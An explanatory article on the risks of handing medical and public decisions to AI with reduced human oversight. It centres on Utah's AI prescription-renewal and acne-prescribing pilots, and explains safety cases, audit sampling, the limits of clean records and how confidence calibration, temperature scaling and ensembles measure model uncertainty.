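# AI in medicine, infrastructure and government without human oversight: the risks, and what confidence monitoring can and cannot catch

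## Which decisions are handed to AI, and what oversight and uncertainty mean

Hospitals, utilities, insurers and government agencies use AI systems to make or prepare decisions that trained people used to make, such as whether to renew a prescription, whether a scan needs a second look, how to balance an electricity network, or whether to pay a claim. In many of these uses, a person still makes the final decision. In others, the decision is autonomous, meaning that it takes effect before anyone has looked at it. Human oversight means that a person can understand, check, correct or stop the system's decisions, and has the time and authority to do so.

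Organisations that want to reduce human oversight without removing it often use uncertainty-aware monitoring. They estimate how likely each output is to be wrong, and use the estimate to decide whether to let the output through, raise a warning, hand the case to a person or stop the system. This is meant to focus limited human attention on the outputs most likely to be wrong. It works only as far as the estimate tracks real errors, and only if the person who receives the doubtful cases can do something useful with them.

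### A prescription renewal from request to pharmacy

A man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has run out of refills and asks an AI service for another 90 days' supply. Utah allows this as an experiment with a company called Doctronic, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. The man proves his identity through an outside company and photographs his pill bottle. Software reads the label, matches the name, and checks Surescripts, a prescription records service. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. If nothing conflicts, a chatbot asks roughly what a doctor would: why he takes the drug, whether it works, what else he takes, whether he has any side effects, allergies or recent illness, and whether he has had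 the usual blood tests. The system then applies clinical guidelines to decide whether to renew the prescription.

The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for sending cases to a physician but gives no numerical score, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the system gives "renew" a confidence score of 0.97, meant to express how likely that output is to be correct, and the operator has set the threshold at 0.95. The order goes to the pharmacy and the man collects his tablets that afternoon. If he instead mentions feeling dizzy when he stands up, and the score drops to 0.80, the system refers the case to a physician, the reviewer, who can approve the request, refuse it or phone him.

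The fallback is for requests that fit neither route, for example because the label is unreadable. Under the Utah agreement, the patient gets a message that the system cannot help and a technical-support e-mail address. In practice, this returns patients to ordinary care, if they have access to it. The last part is the later check, in which physicians review 5–10% of processed renewals each month once the pilot is past its first 1,250 patients. If they find errors, the operator can raise the threshold, shorten the list of eligible drugs or switch the system off, and this feedback makes the process a monitoring loop.

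The threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game. A player can keep $20, or give it back and open a box that holds either $100 or nothing. An AI system gives its confidence that the money is there. Opening the box pays on average once that confidence exceeds 20%. (The paper puts the break-even at 25%, which counts the $20 stake twice.) Scores of 60% and 90% lead to the same decision, so precision matters mainly near the threshold. In the renewal case, if a wrong approval does twenty times the harm of a needless referral, approving is better on average when the chance of error is below one in twenty, which gives a threshold of 0.95. This assumes that the score is calibrated (of outputs scored 0.95, about 95% are correct) and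 that the physician gets the referred cases right.

The 0.97 renewal can still be a confident error, which is a wrong output whose score is high enough to escape referral. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a dispensing record may leave out, including falling kidney function and a hospital's decision to stop a drug whose prescription is still listed as active. If the man does not know that his kidneys are failing, he can answer every question honestly and still go on taking a dose that his body no longer clears properly, because everything the system receives looks routine.

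### Degrees of oversight

Under the strictest arrangement, often called keeping a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give the example of software that screens candidates for a clinical trial while a researcher confirms its selections. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Their example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects and flags those it cannot code or interpret. Watching helps only if the person can step in before the action is complete. Nobody at the company can usefully supervise a prescription renewal that reached the pharmacy four seconds ago, although the pharmacist can see that an AI system issued it and can still send it to a physician.

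A weaker form of oversight is the audit, in which someone reviews decisions after they have taken effect. An audit protects later patients, but it helps the patient already affected only if the harm develops slowly enough for someone to intervene. When nobody reviews the decisions, errors come to light through complaints and injuries, if at all.

Kandikatla and Radeljić also describe a human in command, who keeps ultimate authority over a system's objectives. This seems to describe the organisation more than any one decision, since a ministry can be fully in command of a system even if no official ever reads its individual outputs.

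Utah's pilot moves through these degrees of oversight from strongest to weakest. For the first 250 patients, physicians review each renewal before it goes out. For the next 1,000, they review each one afterwards, and from then on they review only a sample. Decisions therefore become autonomous at patient 251, although a physician still reads every one for some time. Referral by confidence combines different degrees of oversight, because a human approves each doubtful case while the rest are audited or not reviewed at all. A promise that "a human reviews uncertain cases" therefore doesn't specify what happens to the others, which may be nine out of ten cases.

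Individual approval doesn't guarantee much scrutiny either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes ordinary clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review of recent tests or changes in health. This is formally the strictest degree of oversight, but in practice it may be close to none.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

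A decision can be high-stakes if a mistake would do severe or irreversible harm, if the same mistake would affect many people, or if there is little time to catch it.

The severity of possible harm varies widely even among prescriptions. In October 2026 a second company began issuing first-time prescriptions in Utah for eight acne treatments applied to the skin. Its chief executive argues that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Other drugs can do more serious harm. The Utah office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list and adding questions about bleeding before every refill of blood thinners such as apixaban. Harm can also be non-physical. The passage of the European Union's AI Act that Kandikatla and Radeljić quote lists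 fundamental rights alongside health and safety as things oversight should protect, and a wrongful accusation of benefit fraud would clearly harm those rights.

A decision can be harder to reverse than it seems. An agency can pay back a benefit it wrongly stopped, but it cannot always give the claimant back the flat she lost in the meantime. The time available to respond can also range from seconds for a grid controller to weeks for someone appealing a refused insurance claim.

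The biggest change automation makes is to the number of people a single flaw can affect. A doctor's bad habit harms her own patients, whereas software with the same flaw repeats it in every similar case. At an error rate of one in 10,000, an agency that runs five million claims through the system gets 500 wrong decisions, quite possibly all of the same kind and against the same sort of claimant.

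### Two kinds of uncertainty

If the system estimates a 3% chance of a bad reaction to the renewed drug, that figure could describe two quite different situations.

One kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatoric, after the Latin for dice, lies in the case itself. Among a thousand patients with the same age, dose, blood pressure and history, thirty might have a dizzy spell and fall, with nothing in the records to separate them from the other 970. A million more such records would give a developer a more precise estimate of the 3% risk, but wouldn't help identify which patients will fall.

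In the other case, the man is 91 with a transplanted kidney, and the training data included only six people like him. The 3% is little better than a guess, and records of six hundred more such patients might move it to 1% or to 20%. This is called epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, and more data can reduce it.

The kind of uncertainty in a case depends partly on what information the system receives. If it receives only dispensing records, it cannot detect failing kidneys, so it seems to be chance that some patients on the same dose do badly. A blood test would identify those patients, but more dispensing records would not. "More data will not help" often means only that more data of the same sort will not help.

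Whether referring a case to a physician helps depends partly on whether the uncertainty comes from noisy data or from the model's lack of experience. If the data are noisy, a physician who gets the same file cannot resolve the noise any better than the software can, so referral mostly causes delay unless she can order a test or ask a question that the system did not. If the model lacks experience with transplant patients, a physician who has treated them may well do better. A single confidence score does not distinguish these two situations. Canal and colleagues list a separate measure for unfamiliar cases, the out-of-distribution score, which estimates how likely an input is to come from a different population than the training data. They caution that the idea is generally ill-defined until the designer makes assumptions about what sort of difference to look for.

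### Counting the errors

A system that sorts cases can make two kinds of error, whose usual names depend on what counts as a "positive". Here a positive is a request that the system flags as unsafe and refers. The table shows 10,000 invented requests, of which 200 really are unsafe to renew.

| | Unsafe to renew | Safe to renew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System refers | 180 (true positives) | 490 (false positives) | 670 |
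| System approves | 20 (false negatives) | 9,310 (true negatives) | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe requests that the system catches, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of safe requests that it lets through, 9,310 of 9,800, or 95%. Prevalence is the share of all requests that are unsafe, 200 of 10,000, or 2%.

With unsafe requests this rare, physicians who review the 670 referrals will find nothing wrong in 490 of them, nearly three in four. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a system that approved every request would be right in 98% of cases, compared with 94.9% for this one, but would catch none of the 200 unsafe requests.

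The prevalence of unsafe requests can also change while the system stays the same. If the system is moved to a clinic with older and sicker patients, where 10% of requests are unsafe, it will approve 100 dangerous requests per 10,000 instead of 20, assuming its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Those may also shift when the patients change.

Developers feel pressure to reduce false positives because everyone sees these errors. Reviewing physicians in Utah judged 31% of Doctronic's clinical referrals "overly cautious", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and a founder of the company said it could tune the system to approve more. Unless the model itself improves, loosening the setting means fewer needless referrals but more missed dangers.

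### Why oversight is shrinking, and why people object

The reasons for taking people out of these decisions are mostly practical. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of their territory. The Utah office notes that a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while an AI renewal could take minutes. It also cites research that associates failure to take prescribed medicines with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Quicker renewals would address only part of that problem. Doctronic's other founder attributes about 30% of it to friction in getting a prescription, and his examples include being unable to afford the medicine, which a quicker renewal does not fix.

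Cost and speed also matter. HealthDay reports that the acne app costs about $5 a month, not including medicine, while a typical visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. Kandikatla and Radeljić, who favour oversight, concede that review causes delay, which can do harm in an emergency. In some infrastructure, a person may be too slow to take part.

Doctors object mainly that talking with a patient can reveal problems. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says that when a patient asking for a renewal mentions a headache or a rash, a clinician works out whether the drug is causing it. The head of the American Medical Association told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practising alone should meet the same high standards as humans, and that he doubts they can.

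Another worry is who is responsible for a mistake. Each acne prescription the AI writes still carries a clinician's name. Doctronic's terms of service asserted that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the Utah office wants that clause removed. Restoring human oversight does not automatically settle who is responsible. Kandikatla and Radeljić relay a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which a clinician takes the blame for a failure that began in opaque software.

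Humans also make bad decisions, so the fair comparison for AI is the care or service people would otherwise get. Pharmacists in most American states can already issue an emergency refill based on a dispensing record, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. The Utah office cites both facts in defence of the pilot but concedes that neither fully justifies it. A pharmacist talks to the customer and may remember them, and missing test results matter most in long-term illness.

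The comparison also depends on the person. The office cites one estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. For them, the alternative to the AI system may be a 30-day emergency supply or going without. For a patient whose own doctor checks his kidneys twice a year, the same system could easily be worse. Another option is for software to gather the information and a clinician to decide. Jim Hotaling, a surgeon at University of Utah Health, argues for something like this in FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. His example is a tool that found three early cardiac deaths in a young patient's family record. He confirmed the history with the patient, who then received treatment for a dangerous heart rhythm.

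The Utah office's comparison lacks a human error rate. The office concedes in its memorandum that precise national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited, and it gives no figure for how often clinicians renew a drug they should have stopped. Until someone measures that, a regulator can show that an AI system agrees with physicians, but not that its renewals are as safe as theirs.

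## What must be shown before human review is removed

Before an organisation stops reviewing an AI system's decisions, it needs reason to believe that they will be acceptable without review. British regulators have for decades required operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil rigs to set out such reasons in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use and setting.

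### How a safety case is built

The author starts with a claim that someone could prove wrong. "The AI renews prescriptions safely" is too vague. For Doctronic, the Utah renewal service, a better claim might be that renewals issued without prior review cause serious harm in fewer than one in 10,000 cases (an invented figure) among adults in Utah who already take one of the listed drugs. This claim doesn't cover patients in Nevada or drugs the company adds later.

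The author then lists the hazards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy mentions two that a dispensing record may not show. One is a recent pregnancy, when the drug can harm a fetus, and the other is a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant. For each hazard, the author must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and give evidence for each step of the argument. For pregnancy, the author might argue that the chatbot always asks, and support this with logs of it asking and tests of how it handles the answer. Writing this down exposes a gap, because a woman who doesn't yet know she is pregnant will answer no. The author has to add a safeguard, such as dropping the drugs that harm a fetus, or accept the risk openly.

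For systems that learn from data, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), usually called AMLAS. It has six stages, each with a template argument that the developer fills in:

1. Define the component's role and setting, and which of the whole system's safety requirements fall on it. AMLAS assumes that someone has already analysed the hazards of the whole system.
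2. Turn those requirements into properties of a model that one can measure, such as how often it detects a dangerous drug combination and how well it copes with blurred photographs of labels.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For renewals, this might mean enough elderly patients with weak kidneys.
4. Train the model, test it internally and record the choices made.
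5. Verify it on data kept apart from development, because a team that keeps adjusting a model against the same test will eventually pass it.
6. Install the model in the real system, test it there and check that the earlier assumptions still hold.

A general-purpose chatbot fits this scheme less easily, because its developer can't list in advance everything it might tell a patient. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues extend the York approach to general-purpose models. They place the argument about the model within a larger argument that covers the whole system and ethical questions such as fairness and privacy.

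A safety case should also name the conditions that void it, such as a new version of the model, new drugs, different patients or the loss of the prescription database. Doctronic's proposal promises regular updates and "feedback loops" that put clinical outcomes back into training. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company also hopes to add drugs it first left out, such as injectable treatments for diabetes. These changes may well improve the service, but the physicians who reviewed the first renewals were checking an earlier version. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a warning about such "scope creep" from Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar. She argues that a vendor may be able to change a system significantly without facing the same scrutiny once a customer has accepted it.

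A safety case can also be inadequate. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed the plane was safe anyway and left many hazards unresolved. A company that writes the safety case for its own product has an incentive to make the same assumption, so someone outside the company needs the power to reject the case.

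### How much a clean record proves

If physicians review 250 renewals and find nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so any higher rate would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

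For 250 cases with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2%, and for 1,250 it is 0.24%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future cases, and neither assumption is safe in Utah. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost at once for a second or third prescription. Three renewals for one man with failing kidneys are closer to one test than to three. The drug list has about 190 entries, so 250 patients average little more than one per drug. If physicians have reviewed three renewals of a drug without finding a problem, the upper bound on its failure rate is 63% (the 3/n shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers).

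Only approved renewals should count towards n, since those are the ones physicians will stop checking. If the AI approves 72% of requests, as Doctronic's did in its first months, 250 requests yield 180 approvals. Even if none of those 180 is a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.7%.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini express the same limit as a prediction. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, after 250 renewals without a failure, such an observer should expect an 80% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000. That is probably too gloomy, because having "no view" here means starting with the assumption that a 90% failure rate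 is just as likely as a 1% rate. A more optimistic estimate has to be based on something other than the test, such as knowledge of how the system works.

Butler and Finelli applied the same argument to software such as aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The tolerable rate for such software may be one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. This brings extreme reliability only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible amount of testing can establish that they do. A similar doubt applies to Doctronic's plan to have a language model judge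 every patient interaction, because the judge may overlook the same hint in a patient's answer that the first model missed.

Prescription renewal doesn't need to be as reliable as aircraft controls, so testing can do much more to show that a system is reliable enough. At five minutes each, 30,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours, somewhat more than a year's work for one physician. That would be expensive for a pilot program but feasible for a service intended to operate in several states.

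### Doctronic's stages and the licensing board's objection

Before the launch, the main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, whose authors included both of Doctronic's founders. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state cited agreement of more than 99%, and that critics said the finding had not been peer-reviewed. Urgent care also differs from prescription renewal because its patients arrive with a new complaint, while the danger in a renewal is often that the patient has no complaint.

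The signed agreement sets the first stage at 250 patients, counted across all drugs. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article citing Politico, instead reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, a rule that is not in the agreement. Since the drug list has at least nine classes, that rule would have required at least 2,250 reviews, including 250 for blood thinners and related drugs.

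Reports of the second stage differ too. Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for those 1,000 patients. If the physicians found no errors, about 1,000 reviews would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate, and 100 reviews would give 3%.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required levels. The state therefore uses its own judgement to decide whether to move to the next stage.

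The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, most of whose members are doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at every refill, and that patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Its chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed. A blood thinner that was appropriate in January can be dangerous in July if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

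The state declined the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), mainly because physicians were still approving every renewal. It also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the five-member board overseeing the programme consists of AI specialists and includes no doctors. The state's reply deals fairly well with the danger to patients in the first phase. But the board that had raised the concerns was mostly objecting to renewals without reassessment, which begin later. The state replied that the system must show "consistent safety" before then, so the safeguard for those renewals depends heavily on what the first phase can show.

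### The first results

Doctronic's results for the first five months came out in May. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests. Physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious, or about 9% of all requests.

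The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, which suggests fewer than 250 patients. If there had been 200 requests, the AI would have recommended renewal in 144. The first physician would not have agreed with 13 of those recommendations, and about four would have remained unresolved after the second review. With so few cases, 91% agreement is consistent with a true rate between about 85% and 95%.

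The 97% is less impressive than it seems because the second physician saw only the cases over which the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could not lower the score. If second physicians had also reviewed the 91% that the first approved, and had hesitated over 9% of those, both doctors would have approved only 83% of the AI's recommendations.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is the state's best defence, because if two competent doctors differ over one renewal in eleven, no system could do much better than 91% on this measure. The state also has Doctronic rate each disagreement by its medical risk, which is sensible, since a dispute over an antihistamine matters less than one over a blood thinner. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic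 AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months in, no disagreement had ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk" and nobody had reported a serious incident.

With so few patients, the lack of serious incidents is weak evidence of safety. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a group of 200 would still include no such case 82% of the time.

Mello objected in March that no independent evaluation was planned, according to the summary of her article in Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state has since started one. So far there seem to be no published findings from it and no announcement that Doctronic has reached its second phase, although ABC News reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement runs for only 12 months from October 2025, with one possible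 extension of up to a year.

Even a good result would apply only to the current settings. If Doctronic loosens them to approve more requests, as it has said it can, the state will need a new agreement rate.

### A pass mark for acne prescriptions

Utah's newer agreements are more specific. Nolla Health, the company behind the acne prescriptions, has an app that scores the condition from photographs of the face. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists what the company must achieve before each reduction in review. The AI's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must catch every "hard stop", meaning a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug and should be sent straight to a physician. HealthDay (2026) gives the number of patients in each stage.

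| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians review before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Condition for moving on | Measures listed, no pass mark | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

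Two physicians review each of Nolla's first-phase prescriptions, and a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. This arrangement avoids some of the doubts about Doctronic's figures. A third company, August AI, will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic does, and will also screen these patients for suicidal thoughts. It too starts with prescribers reviewing each refill before release, and it needs written approval from regulators before it reduces the prescribers' role.

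A pass mark of 95% is much better than none, but a sample of a hundred patients is too small to measure agreement very precisely. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If the state applies the rule to exactly the first hundred patients, a system whose true rate is 92% would have about an 18% chance of passing, and one whose true rate is 96% would have about a 21% chance of failing.

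The condition on hard stops may be the weaker of the two, although it sounds stricter, because very few patients may have had a hard stop. If there were five among the first hundred and the app caught them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would still be 45%. Waiting for more such patients would be slow, and they are the people most at risk if the app fails. Nolla could instead test the app on invented patients who each have a reason not to receive the drug. Sixty of these without a miss would lower the bound to about 5%, at least for the kinds of hard stop that the testers had thought of.

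### What a 10% audit finds

In the last phase physicians see only a sample, so a bad decision can go unnoticed because it isn't in the sample. A random 10% audit has a 90% chance of missing any given bad decision. The chance that it misses all of k bad decisions is 0.9ᵏ, which first falls below 10% when k is 22, so the system has to make about 22 bad decisions before the audit has a 90% chance of including even one. On average, the auditors will have seen about two of those 22. With a 5% audit, the lowest rate the Doctronic agreement allows, the number rises from 22 to 45.

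If one approved renewal in 1,000 is bad and the service issues 1,000 a month, it will take nearly two years to make 22 bad decisions. These calculations assume that auditors recognise every bad decision they see. If they recognise only half, a 10% audit is only as effective as a 5% one.

An audit's precision depends on the number of cases reviewed, and hardly at all on their percentage of the total. In a month with 300 renewals, a 10% audit means 30 reviews, and if they find no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. With 30,000 renewals, the same percentage means 3,000 reviews, and a clean result lowers that upper bound to 0.1%. A percentage rule is therefore weakest when the service is small and new, which is also when people know least about it. The state could set a minimum number of reviews a month, and a separate minimum for riskier drugs so that a few blood-thinner renewals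 aren't missed among thousands for allergy tablets. These minimums would not be enough to detect a later decline in performance.

### Why agreement with a doctor is not a good outcome

The lisinopril patient in the earlier example doesn't know that his kidneys are failing. A physician who reads the same file as the AI will probably agree to the renewal, which raises the agreement rate but leaves the patient on the wrong dose.

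This limits the Utah figures, because Doctronic's reviewers judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. They could ask for more, and did in 9% of cases, but a reviewer who sees only the file may have no reason to ask. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient's condition is getting worse. An agreement rate can't measure how often the AI and the reviewer both miss this.

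An agreement rate also uses the doctor's decision as the standard of what is right. If physicians habitually renew a drug for too long, a system that copies them will score very well. For the same reason, the rate can understate how well the AI performs. In Doctronic's urgent-care study, experts re-examined the cases where the two diagnoses differed and preferred the AI's in 36.1% of them. An agreement rate would have counted all of these against the AI. It also doesn't measure the benefit to a patient who gets his tablets in ten minutes and would otherwise have gone without. The Utah office acknowledged at about three months that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

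Under the agreement, Doctronic must tell the state about any complaint or harm "of which Participant becomes aware", and it reviews clinical outcomes once a year. But someone who arrives in hospital with a bleeding ulcer has little reason to tell Doctronic, and the hospital may not know that an AI renewed the drug. The last phase adds only measures of patient satisfaction and speed, and a harmful renewal can score well on both.

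To find out whether patients do better or worse, the state could match AI renewals to hospital records and compare these patients with similar ones whose clinics renewed their prescriptions. The comparison would be unreliable because, as the Utah office notes, patients choose the service themselves, in ways nobody has measured. Randomly assigning willing patients to the AI or a telehealth doctor would solve that problem but require many patients. If 1% of patients normally end up in hospital with a drug problem within 90 days, detecting a rise to 1.5% would take about 7,700 people in each group (at the usual 5% significance and 80% power). Doctronic's first two phases cover 1,250 in total. Comparing blood pressure, kidney function and potassium levels after 90 days would take far fewer patients, and for someone taking lisinopril these measures are fairly close to the outcomes that matter.

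## How a predictive model's confidence is measured

Agreement rates and audits measure a system's average performance, but an operator who wants to send only the doubtful cases to a person needs a confidence score for each case. Researchers understand these scores best for models that pick from a fixed list of answers or predict a quantity, such as those that read scans or estimate risk.

### The raw score

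A model that looks for bleeding in brain scans first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. A function called the softmax then converts the logits into shares that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the logit for "bleed" is 4 and the logit for "no bleed" is 1, the share for "bleed" is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or about 0.95. Although this share looks like a probability, the formula does not ensure that the model is right in 95% of the cases that get this score.

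Training can make a network's confidence exceed its accuracy. Developers adjust the network to raise the probability it assigns to the correct answer in each training case. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues pointed out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that a large network that already classifies nearly every training case correctly can keep improving on this measure just by becoming more confident. In one of their tests, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities were getting worse. Researchers had found in 2005 that the networks of the time were usually well calibrated, so the later gains in accuracy seem to have come with worse calibration, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause.

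Not every network is overconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of methods for readings taken from the body, concludes that the raw outputs of standard networks are often quite good estimates of uncertainty. An operator can't tell whether its own network is overconfident without measuring.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

A perfectly calibrated model's accuracy matches its confidence at every score, but no test set has enough cases scored at exactly 0.953 to check this directly. Analysts therefore sort the cases into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

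ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The table works this out for 1,000 invented scans.

| Confidence | Scans | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | **0.064** |

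An ECE of 0.064 is fairly typical. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies, reports a median ECE of 0.08 on data like the training data and 0.17 on data that differed from it. Only 19 of the 78 studies reported any measure of calibration.

The ECE can still mislead, because it gives a gap near the top of the scale no more weight than the same gap in the middle. Near the top, a gap of a few points can double or triple the error rate. A hospital that accepts the 500 results in the top bin without review would expect 4% of them, or 20, to be wrong, but would get 50 errors. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, doesn't help either, because it is 0.08 and comes from the middle bin, whose scans the hospital might have referred anyway.

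The ECE also doesn't measure whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 90% of scans and gives every scan a confidence of 0.90. Its ECE is zero, but no threshold could pick out its errors. To test this separation, analysts remove cases step by step, starting with the least confident, and plot the error rate among the remaining cases against the share that remains (the coverage). This plot is called a risk-coverage curve. If errors cluster among the least confident cases, the error rate falls quickly and the area under the curve is small.

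### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to fix a miscalibrated model is to divide every logit by the same number, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With a temperature of 2, for example, the logits 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence in "bleed" falls from 0.95 to 0.82.

Developers choose the temperature using labelled cases kept out of training. They pick the value that gives the correct answers to those cases the highest overall probability. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) set aside 15% of their training images for this and searched for a temperature between 0.25 and 5. They measured the result on a third group of images, because a temperature nearly always looks good on the cases used to choose it.

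Temperature scaling often works well on average. In the fetal ultrasound review, it was the most common correction and cut the ECE by a median of 56%. But *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* notes that it adds no information about any single case, because it makes the same adjustment to all of them. The model's answer stays the same because the largest logit is still the largest. When there are only two possible answers, the ranking of cases by confidence also stays the same, so a hospital that refers the least confident 10% of brain scans will refer the same scans and miss the same errors. Temperature scaling affects referrals only if the hospital uses a fixed cut-off, such as 0.95, because it changes how many scans fall below it.

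### Ensembles

An ensemble can give information about a single case. In the usual version, which goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), a developer trains the same network several times from different random starting points. The copies all learn from the same data and mostly agree on familiar cases, but they may disagree on unusual ones because they fill gaps in the data differently. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on medical imaging, describes this disagreement as the uncertainty signal.

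Suppose five models each estimate the chance that a scan shows a bleed. On one scan, all five give 60%. On another, three give 95% and two give 7.5%, which also averages 60%. The agreement on the first scan suggests that the scan itself is ambiguous, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement on the second comes from a gap in what the models have learned, which is called epistemic uncertainty.

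Analysts can separate the two with entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for an even chance. Both scans have an average probability of 60%, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Analysts then calculate the entropy of each model's prediction and average the results. For the first scan, this average is also 0.97 bits, so none of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models. For the second, it is only 0.33 bits, because each model's probability is fairly close to 0% or 100%, and the remaining 0.64 bits come from disagreement.

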